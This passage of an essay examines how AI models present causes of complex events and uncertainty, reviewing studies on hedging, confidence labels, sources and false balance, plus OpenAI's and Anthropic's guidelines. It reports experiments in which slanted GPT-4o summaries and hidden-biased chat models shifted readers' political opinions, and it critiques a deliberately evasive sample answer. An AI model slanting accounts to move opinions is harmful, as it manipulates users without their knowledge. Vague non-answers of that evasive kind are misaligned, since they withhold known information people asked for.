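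White and colleagues suggest that this is because students learn about Pearl Harbor in history class and about 11 September mostly from the media. They published only a one-page abstract, without a sample size, and two events can't show that schooling made the difference. The result still suggests that explanations people have heard before come to them more easily, whether or not they are true. If AI companies use people's ratings to train their models, a familiar story with one cause may get a better rating than a more accurate answer.

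Feeling satisfied is also different from understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets. People rated their understanding much lower after trying to write out how the devices worked.

### How explanations change what people expect

The way people explain a past event affects what they expect to happen next. When inflation rose sharply in the United States in 2021, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues asked more than 10,000 households and about 100 academic experts why. The households gave simpler explanations than the experts, with more about supply problems and less about demand. They also often gave politically charged reasons such as government mismanagement. In experiments, Andre's team gave people different explanations for the rise, which changed how much inflation they expected in future.

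In *Crash Narratives*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2022) looked for a similar effect among investors. They measured how closely each day's *Wall Street Journal* articles resembled the newspaper's coverage just after the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. They compared the results with a survey in which investors estimate the probability of a crash in the next six months.

Private investors thought a crash was more likely on days after the paper published articles of this kind, especially when many people were searching for stock market news. Professional investors showed no such effect. Articles that only used the same words as the 1987 coverage didn't have this effect either, so the way the articles told the story seems to have mattered. Stories in the style of 1929 had little effect.

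Goetzmann and colleagues argue that real economic news should affect both groups equally, so the difference must come from the stories. This is plausible, but private investors may react more strongly to the same bad news. Andre's experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because his team decided who received which explanation.

Private investors in the survey already put the chance of a crash about 14 percentage points higher than option prices implied. An assistant that compares today's market fall with the 1987 crash could therefore frighten a reader into selling, even if it makes no prediction. The assistant should make the comparison only if it can say what the two falls have in common.

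### How people react to uncertain advisers and news reports

Advisers often worry that people will stop listening if they admit they are unsure. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

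Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones. But they did not object to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was a seemingly confident adviser who added "probably", which people disliked. Participants apparently disliked advisers for seeming unsure of themselves, not for describing an event as uncertain.

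Stating a range can make advice more persuasive. In all but one of a set of studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were more inclined to replace their own forecast with an adviser's when the adviser's came with a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This helps advisers whose ranges are accurate, but it also means an assistant could persuade people with a made-up range such as "60–70% likely".

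*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. The researchers added uncertainty to short news texts, either as a numerical range or in words. Ranges reduced readers' trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the number might be higher or lower reduced it more. Some texts covered contested topics such as immigration and climate change. Readers' existing views affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

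*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive effects, while reports of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative ones. One likely reason is that readers can see from a range how wrong the number could be. When experts disagree, readers learn that some of them are wrong but not which ones, and can more easily pick the side they already favoured.

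An answer that presents competing hypotheses has to report disagreement, so readers may trust the assistant less. Some of that loss of trust is appropriate, because readers who learn that historians disagree about 1914 should have less faith in any single account. But they may also start to doubt what historians agree on, such as the order in which the powers mobilised. Stating the agreed facts first reduces this risk.

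### Hedges in AI answers

The wording of an AI answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% after "I'm sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", which gives little indication of confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

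The chat models tested at the time produced "I'm not sure", their most common hedge, 2,338 times, about three times as often as "I'm not entirely sure". The phrase made people ignore the answer almost completely, which is appropriate for a guess but not for an explanation that is 60% likely.

Other researchers tested hedges in longer, more realistic answers in September 2023. They gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers, half of them wrong, that were based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but...").

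| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and made them more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. But people who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, so a company that measured only trust would have removed the more useful hedge.

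The group without AI answers did best, mainly because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with only 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges helped overall because so many of the answers were wrong. When an answer was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of participants who got the question right from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the answer was correct, the hedge lowered that share from 92.2% to 89.2%.

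These figures give a rough estimate of when hedging every answer would help readers. If the assistant is right with probability p, a first-person hedge raises readers' accuracy by 8.4 × (1 − p) percentage points and lowers it by 3.0 × p. The gain and loss are equal when p is about 0.74, or about 0.57 for the impersonal hedge. An assistant that is right more often than this would make its readers less accurate by hedging every answer. Current assistants answer most factual questions correctly, so they should hedge only where they are more likely to be wrong.

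Participants also interpreted hedges differently. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only ten thought the question itself was hard. A few suspected that the company wanted to avoid liability. These differences may not matter much for a factual question, but if an assistant writes "I'm not sure why the war began", the reader may conclude that the assistant doesn't know but a historian would. The assistant should therefore say whether experts are uncertain or only the assistant is.

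*"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), a study of human speakers, suggests that people also discount personal statements of confidence. In both cases, the first person seems to turn a claim about the world into one about the speaker, so readers give it less weight.

### Length, explanations and sources

Readers who can't check an answer often judge it by how thorough it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, each with an explanation. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

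The models gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations could tell correct answers from wrong ones only 59% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. So the models had useful information about their own mistakes, but their explanations gave readers very little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

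In a second experiment, the researchers varied how confident the explanation sounded and how long it was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Other answers contained only a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

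People responded sensibly to the confidence wording. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant with faithful uncertainty by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's own confidence. Readers' estimates of how likely the assistant's answers were to be right then became much more accurate. But their own answers didn't improve. Most people had no expert knowledge, so even when they realised an answer was doubtful, they didn't know what to choose instead. This is a reason for an assistant answering a question about causes to name the main alternative as well as say that its explanation is uncertain.

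An experiment in August 2024 separated the effects of explanations and sources. The 308 American participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer that was right or wrong. Some answers had an explanation written by ChatGPT-4o, some had links found by the search engine Perplexity, and some had both or neither. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

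| What came with the AI's answer | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the AI was right and gave no sources, 71% wanted to ask one without an explanation, compared with 28% with an explanation. Sources were more useful because they made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

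Of the 308 participants, though, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

Some participants noticed when an answer contradicted itself. The answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

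### Confidence labels in chatbots

Some designers want chatbots to show how reliable each answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

The interviewees wanted to see how confident a chatbot was, but disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. When a chatbot says how confident it is about a cause, people could also mistake the figure for how much that cause contributed to the event.

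In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers wrote correct and incorrect versions of each answer. Some screenshots had no indicator, while others had source icons or showed high or low confidence in different ways.

Labeling an answer as high confidence raised its perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was correct made almost exactly the same difference. Both effects are small, but it is worrying that the label mattered as much as correctness, especially because one of the wrong answers recommended a maximum dose several times the correct one.

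Once the researchers told participants whether the answer had been right, differences between the types of indicator disappeared, and correctness became by far the strongest influence on trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer had been labelled highly confident, though this effect was small. They conclude that indicators should err on the side of caution.

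People seem to overestimate how often they check AI answers. About 95% of survey respondents said they checked at least some of the time, but most participants in the 2024 experiment never opened a source. The two groups faced different situations, and people may check more when an answer affects their own lives. Even so, an assistant shouldn't rely on readers following its links to find the caveats.

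### Applying the results to contested causes

These experiments on AI answers all used questions with known answers. The studies of advisers concerned events whose outcomes would soon be known, and those of news readers concerned statistics. None of this research covered the disputed cause of a war or a market crash, or tested whether readers could apply an explanation to a new case.

Some of the findings probably apply to explanations of complex events too. A long, coherent explanation of a war is likely to impress readers for the same reasons that one about physics does. The effect may be stronger, because readers can't check a claim about causes as easily as a population figure.

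Readers are less likely to revise their trust in an explanation of a complex event, however. Warren and colleagues' participants stopped caring about the labels once they learned the right answer, but someone who asks why the First World War began, or why shares fell 0.6% on a Monday, will never be given one. Few events get an official inquiry like the one into the Iberian blackout, so the reader's first impression of the assistant's confidence will usually remain.

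Sources may also help less than they did in the 2024 experiment, where the links mostly led to accurate information. Several newspapers can repeat the same doubtful explanation of a market fall, so a reader who opens three links may only become more confident in it.

Inconsistency is also a less reliable sign of error in explanations of complex events. Two statements about Brazil's population that don't fit together show that something is wrong, but two rival explanations for the outbreak of war in 1914 may accurately reflect the research. A reader who skims could mistake them for a contradiction unless the assistant attributes them to different historians.

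The accuracy figures don't apply to disputed causes. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as whether readers can say which facts are agreed, which explanation has more support and what evidence would change the conclusion.

### When AI accounts of history change opinions

Readers can also draw political conclusions from an explanation of a past event. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the history of ethnic minorities. The GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate, but some had a deliberate liberal or conservative slant.

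Afterwards, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

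A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default AI summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference.

The evidence is strongest for the liberal slant, because that slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives. The conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect in any of the three groups, even though the overall difference was significant, so that result needs repeating. It also shows only that GPT-4o's summaries differed in effect from Wikipedia's, not that Wikipedia's were neutral. Newer models may have different slants.

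Slanted conversations can also influence people. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed political topics with a model that was neutral or had a hidden liberal or conservative bias. Those given a biased model moved towards its bias in their opinions and in how they divided a public budget, whatever their own party. Recognising the bias didn't protect them, although people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

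If accurate summaries can move opinions, a general warning such as "AI answers may be biased" seems inadequate, and so does fact-checking each sentence. The slant can lie in which causes an assistant includes and how much space it gives each one. An answer about the war in Ukraine could be correct throughout and still spend four paragraphs on NATO and one on Putin's aims.

Giving both explanations, with the evidence for each, might reduce the effect, but neither study tested that. A direct test would randomly assign readers to see a single account, competing hypotheses, or an explicit statement of uncertainty about the same war. It would then measure their political opinions, their trust in the assistant, and whether they could correctly describe what historians agree and disagree about.

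## Choosing the form of the answer and wording the confidence

Once an assistant has tested the rival explanations, it has to decide how to present them. It can give a single account, set out competing hypotheses, or state its uncertainty explicitly. There are good arguments for each approach, but each can mislead when used on the wrong question.

### One clear answer

Most people ask why something happened because they want to use the answer, even if only to follow the news, and a single account is the easiest to use. An engineer in another country who learns that the Iberian blackout began with a loss of control over voltage can check how the local grid controls voltage. A long list of contributing factors gives the engineer no obvious place to start.

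A definite answer is also easier to prove wrong. If the assistant writes that an inflation report caused a fall in share prices, anyone can check whether prices dropped when the report came out. No fact could contradict the claim that "a range of factors weighed on shares". The philosopher Karl Popper valued scientific theories for what they ruled out, and the same standard should apply to explanations of events.

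The weakness of this argument is that readers seldom check. Most participants in the 2024 experiment on sources never opened a link, and a coherent story can persuade people even when it is false. An error in a single account may therefore go unnoticed even if it is easy to find.

The usual failure is to invent the middle of a causal chain. An assistant may have good evidence for the first and last events and fill in the rest with whatever normally happens. Given only that inflation figures came out in the morning and that shares closed lower, it might write that investors grew nervous over lunch and started selling, which nobody reported. The assistant can catch such sentences by checking which source or observation supports each link in its draft. It should delete any unsupported link or call it a guess.

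### Rival explanations and false balance

A single account hides any disagreement among specialists. A student who has only heard Fischer's explanation of 1914 will be baffled by Clark's book. The problem is worse when many people use the same assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If millions of students got the same story about 1914 from one assistant, few people outside universities would know that historians still argue about it.

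Presenting competing hypotheses lets readers judge for themselves only if they know enough to do so. Someone who has never studied the July Crisis can't weigh Krumeich's reading of the Russian mobilisation against McMeekin's. An assistant that presents both should therefore normally say which explanation it thinks has more support, and why.

The main danger of this form is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported and a poorly supported explanation as equals. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. In just over half of the articles, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, even though climate scientists largely agreed on the first view for most of that period.

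Readers can misjudge how much experts agree even when they are told how many hold each view. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling the questions on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were split.

This suggests that an assistant should not give a marginal view its own spokesperson and a paragraph as long as the main view's, but should instead explain why most specialists reject it. An unfamiliar minority view may take more words to explain than a familiar majority one, so the assistant should state how much support each view has rather than rely on length to show it.

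### Admitting that nobody knows

Admitting uncertainty protects people from invented causes. An assistant that is allowed to answer "nobody knows yet" has less reason to repeat whatever explanation is available, such as the "atmospheric vibration" that news agencies reported on the day of the Iberian blackout. The person also learns that it's worth asking again later.

Some uncertainty remains about the cause of nearly every complex event, so an assistant could always answer that the cause is uncertain and never be wrong. But that answer would be useless because it leaves out what is known. Specialists know a great deal about why the First World War began, and a reader told only that "historians still disagree" learns none of it. A single account is also misleading because it leaves out the disagreement.

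A good statement of uncertainty is specific to the event. It tells the person what investigators have established, which explanations they have ruled out, and what they still need to find out. "Markets are complex, and many factors may have contributed" includes none of this and could be written about any day on the stock market. After the blackout, for example, it was useful to know that the Spanish operator had found no intrusion into its control systems. Without that information, a reader might have taken "nobody knows" as a reason to keep believing in a cyberattack.

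### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the 27 October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) asks models to focus on evidence from reliable sources when a question is factual. When there are several significant views, models should give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications".

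OpenAI also asks models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the person does. The more uncertain the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could cause, the more important this becomes. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

When to hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, which this order alone doesn't show. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.7, 0, −0.3 and −1, and the assistant's explanation is right with probability p. A confident answer has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A hedged answer has an expected score of 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p), or p − 0.3. The assistant does best by saying nothing, which scores 0, if p is below 0.3, hedging if p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and answering confidently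 if p is above 0.7.

If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of 1, perhaps because the person is about to cash out their savings, the threshold for a confident answer rises to about 0.93. The assistant should therefore state an explanation that is 80% likely to be right plainly when the penalty is 1 point, but hedge it when the penalty is 4. All these scores are illustrative, but both sets follow OpenAI's order.

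In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. In the good answer, the model gives the reasons that reports suggest, adds a possible reason of its own, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. In one of the two bad answers, the model states the reason as a fact, and in the other it says only that it isn't sure and that everything is speculation.

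The good answer separates reported reasons from the model's own suggestions, which is useful for any causal question. But "there are reports" doesn't tell the reader whose reports they are. Even confirmation from Acme wouldn't settle the matter, since companies tend to give flattering reasons for their acquisitions.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since August. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The second, on 29 October, was much larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reports that the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value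 as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and reports that OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's aims, even if individual passages have changed. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

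Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) relies more on judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to be calibrated, which means conveying neither more nor less confidence than Claude has. Claude should follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body. It should also represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and be accurate and thorough on politically sensitive topics.

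The constitution by Askell and colleagues calls it "epistemic cowardice" to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or placate someone, and counts this as a breach of honesty. It also counts creating a false impression through selective emphasis, misleading implication or statements that are only technically true as deception. That would cover "shares fell amid worries about inflation" if the assistant had no evidence that the worries caused the fall, because "amid", like "ahead of", hints at a cause without stating one.

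Both companies say these documents describe what they want, and admit that their models don't always comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec.

### Where the rules leave causal questions open

OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention works well when the most widely accepted explanation is also the best supported, but for causal questions the two often differ. If public acceptance counted, an answer about the Civil War would give the most space to states' rights, the most popular explanation in the 2011 Pew survey. OpenAI gives extra weight to views that reliable sources support. This helps with the Civil War, but it helps less with a market fall, where several respectable newspapers may repeat one doubtful explanation. Anthropic's test has a similar gap, because Askell and colleagues don't specify whose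 consensus matters.

An assistant can limit its count to people who have studied the event itself. For 1914 that means historians of the period rather than historians in general, and for the blackout, the engineers who had the grid data.

A second difficulty is that OpenAI lists historical counterfactuals among the things nobody can answer definitively. Calling something a necessary cause always involves a counterfactual, so a strict reading would require a hedge on every such claim, even the well-supported ones. The assistant should instead hedge a counterfactual according to how well people understand the system. Nobody can rerun the events of 28 April 2025, but engineers understand the grid well enough to be confident that it would have stayed up if the voltage had stayed within limits. They can be much less confident about what would have happened if one more thermal plant had been running.

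Both documents also treat disagreement mostly as a matter of perspectives. This suits moral and political questions, but it suits causal questions less well because an event can have several causes at once. Presenting fear of NATO and a wish to control Ukraine as two perspectives on Russia's invasion implies that the reader must choose between them.

In the constitution's closest example to a causal question, a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Askell and colleagues say that Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but could point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. This is good advice about choosing what to emphasise without deceiving anyone, but, like the question about Acme, it doesn't help an assistant decide how to treat a dispute among experts.

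### Choosing the form

The form should depend mainly on what specialists know about the event. The table covers four common situations.

| State of knowledge | Form | Possible opening sentence | What the answer must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled among specialists | Single account | "The southern states seceded to protect slavery." | The main evidence, and why specialists reject any popular rival |
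| One leading explanation | Single account, with the runner-up | "A software failure is the most likely reason for the cancellations." | The evidence that favours it, the strongest alternative, and the weakest link |
| Specialists divided | Competing hypotheses | "Historians agree on how the war began but not on which decisions mattered most." | The agreed facts first, then the best evidence for each view and how much support it has |
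| Too early to know | Explicit uncertainty | "Nobody knows yet why Spain lost power." | What is established, what investigators have ruled out, and when better evidence is due |

To find the right row, the assistant can first check whether anyone has had the time and the records to investigate. If not, it is too early to know, however many confident articles have appeared. If specialists have investigated, the assistant should look for recent reviews or official reports that describe the state of opinion, since one dissenting professor doesn't mean the field is divided.

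The line between one leading explanation and a settled question is less clear. A sensible rule is to mention the second most likely explanation if it could change what the person believes or does. In the airline example, the software failure had a probability of 0.60 and the crew shortage 0.33, so leaving out the crew shortage would mislead the passenger. If the figures were 0.97 and 0.02, mentioning the crew shortage would only add clutter.

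Different parts of one question can belong in different rows. After the Spanish government and the grid operator both reported in June 2025, the claim that excessive voltage caused the blackout belonged in the first row, but the reason for the excessive voltage was still in dispute. An assistant that used one form of answer for both would have been either too confident about why the voltage rose or too cautious about its role in the blackout.

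Some events don't fit the table. On a quiet trading day, the best answer may be that the index moved by a normal amount for no particular reason. This differs from "too early to know" because nobody will investigate and no better explanation is coming. The records of some decisions may stay closed for decades, and then the assistant should say so rather than suggest that an answer is coming soon.

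The assistant rarely knows who is asking. For judging risky requests, Askell and colleagues recommend imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. The exercise also works for questions about why an event happened. Of 1,000 people who ask why shares fell, most are probably curious and a few are deciding whether to sell. A short explanation followed by one sentence about its weakest point adds little reading for the curious and could save the others from a bad decision.

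### Putting the hedge in the right place

An explanation usually contains several claims, and they are rarely equally certain. Suppose an explanation depends on five claims, of which four are each 99% certain and the fifth is 60% likely given the others. The whole explanation then has a probability of about 58%. If the assistant puts "probably" in front of all of it, the reader will doubt four claims that are almost certain and won't know which one is weak, even though "probably" is roughly right for the explanation as a whole.

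The sentence "Austria-Hungary may have attacked Serbia with German support in order to provoke Russia" has this problem. The attack and the support are facts, and only the motive is in dispute. A better version is:

> Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia with German support. Historians disagree about whether German leaders also wanted a war with Russia.

An assistant may be unsure whether a supposed cause happened, whether it contributed to the outcome, or how much difference it made, and each doubt calls for different wording. If the sale itself is in doubt, the assistant can write "The fund may have sold bank shares." If the sale is established but its effect is in doubt, it can write "The fund sold bank shares, which may have lowered the index." If both are established but the effect was probably small, it can write "The sale lowered the index, but probably not by much."

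The assistant should also separate how likely an explanation is from how good the evidence for it is. An hour after the first cancellations, it might put the chance of a software failure at 60% based on two news reports. It might give the same figure a month later, when engineers have examined every log and narrowed the possibilities to two. The first estimate could change by the evening, while the second will probably stay the same. A passenger deciding whether to book with the airline again would want to know which kind of estimate they were getting.

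American intelligence agencies make this distinction formally. Under a 2015 directive on analytic standards, analysts express the likelihood of an event with one set of terms and their confidence in the judgement with another, and may not combine the two in one sentence. A reader could easily take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean almost anything. An assistant can follow the same practice in ordinary language:

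> A software failure is the most likely reason. So far that rests on two early news reports, so it could easily change.

Attribution shows the reader where a claim comes from and whether its source has an interest in it. "Red Eléctrica, which runs the grid, says that power plants broke the rules" gives the reader a reason for caution that "reports suggest" does not. The assistant still has to use its own judgement. If an official inquiry has contradicted a government's explanation, the assistant should say so rather than present the explanation as just one side's opinion.

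Mentioning specific evidence that would change the answer, and that could realistically turn up, also helps. For example, "If the fund's next filing shows that it kept its bank shares, this explanation is wrong" lets the reader check later and makes a tentative answer almost as easy to refute as a confident one. "New information may emerge" is useless because it gives the reader nothing to check.

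### Probability words

Words such as "probably" save space, but people understand them differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

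The 2015 directive deals with this by giving each term a range.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An assistant can use this scale to keep its wording consistent, so that "likely" doesn't mean 55% in one answer and 95% in another. "May", "might" and "could" are missing from the scale because they mean only that something is possible. They are fine for a passing suggestion, but an assistant shouldn't use them to state the main claim of an answer.

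Readers don't have the table in front of them, and other organisations define the words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for anything above 66%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people who read sentences from the panel's reports interpreted its terms as closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term reduced the misunderstanding.

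This finding partly conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 rule that models should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. The rule makes sense for casual conversation and for causal claims where any figure would be a guess. But when a number comes from a calculation, such as a climate study's estimate of how much warming raised the chance of a heatwave, leaving it out would omit the most informative part of the evidence. A sensible compromise is to use a word from the scale by default and add the range when it has a solid basis or when the person is about to make an important decision.

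OpenAI's suggested phrases also don't make clear whether experts are unsure or only the assistant is. A sentence like "Nobody has confirmed that the fund was selling" shows that the uncertainty isn't only the assistant's.

### One market question, answered four ways

Suppose a share index closes 2.2% lower on a Thursday. At 8:30 a.m., before the market opened, the government published inflation figures well above forecasts. Share futures fell 0.8% within five minutes, and short-term bond yields jumped. The index opened 0.8% down and stayed there until 1 p.m. It then lost another 1.4 percentage points by the close, with bank shares falling most. Two news agencies reported that a large investment fund was being forced to sell its bank shares, but both relied on the same unnamed source, and the fund denied the report.

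Someone asks that evening why the market fell. Here is a bad single account:

> Shares fell 2.2% today because inflation was higher than expected. Investors realised that interest rates would stay high for longer, and they sold faster in the afternoon as fear spread among them.

The first sentence attributes the whole fall to something that explains only about a third of it. The spreading fear is an invented causal link between the morning's news and the afternoon's losses. The answer also leaves out the bank shares, which are the best clue to what happened after 1 p.m.

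Competing hypotheses can be just as misleading:

> Some analysts blame today's fall in share prices on inflation, while others point to forced selling by a fund, profit-taking or political uncertainty. Each may have played a role.

Precise timing and a matching jump in bond yields support the inflation explanation, and one anonymous source supports the forced selling explanation. Nothing supports the last two, which seem to be there only to lengthen the list. The answer gives all four equal weight and presents inflation and forced selling as rival views, even though they would explain different parts of the day.

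The third bad answer is the most cautious:

> It's impossible to know for certain why markets move on any given day. Many factors may have contributed to today's decline, and you should consult a financial adviser before making any decisions.

Every word of this is defensible, and the person has learned nothing. It could have been written before the market opened.

A good answer uses a different form for each part of the day:

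> The index fell 2.2% in two stages. The first 0.8 percentage points were almost certainly a reaction to this morning's inflation figures, which were much higher than expected. Share futures dropped and bond yields jumped within minutes of the figures' release. The other 1.4 points came after 1 p.m., mostly from bank shares, and nobody has confirmed why. Two news agencies say that a large fund was being forced to sell, but they rely on the same unnamed source, and the fund denies it. If its lenders confirm the sales, forced selling will become the most likely explanation.

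This answer is about 60 words longer than the longest of the bad answers but still takes less than half a minute to read. It uses "almost certainly" for the morning, which the timing of the moves in futures and bond yields justifies, and expresses doubt only about the afternoon.

### When someone just wants the reason

Some people will read even that answer and reply, "Just give me the reason." They are entitled to a shorter answer, though the evidence hasn't become any stronger. The assistant should cut detail and keep the level of confidence:

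> High inflation figures this morning, then a fall in bank shares that nobody has explained yet.

Specialists who disagree about the details often agree on a broader description, which the assistant can use as an honest short answer. In June 2025, the Spanish government and the grid operator disagreed about who had let the voltage rise, but an assistant could have written "the voltage got too high and power plants shut down" without taking sides. A description can also be too broad to explain anything, as in "Shares fell because more people wanted to sell."

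OpenAI's system of authority levels supports the same conclusion. In the 2025 edition, the rule about expressing uncertainty is a guideline, which a user can override by implying that they want something else. The rule against misleading people is a stronger default that only an explicit instruction can override. A request for brevity therefore lets the assistant drop a caveat, but doesn't let it claim that the inflation figures caused the whole fall. The assistant has to keep the caveat if the short answer would be false without it.

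One of OpenAI's examples is less helpful for causal questions. A frustrated user writes that they don't want to hear about both sides, and the model agrees to present things from the user's perspective from then on. That may be fine for a political argument, but it would mean changing a causal explanation to suit the person who asked.

### When someone has a favourite cause

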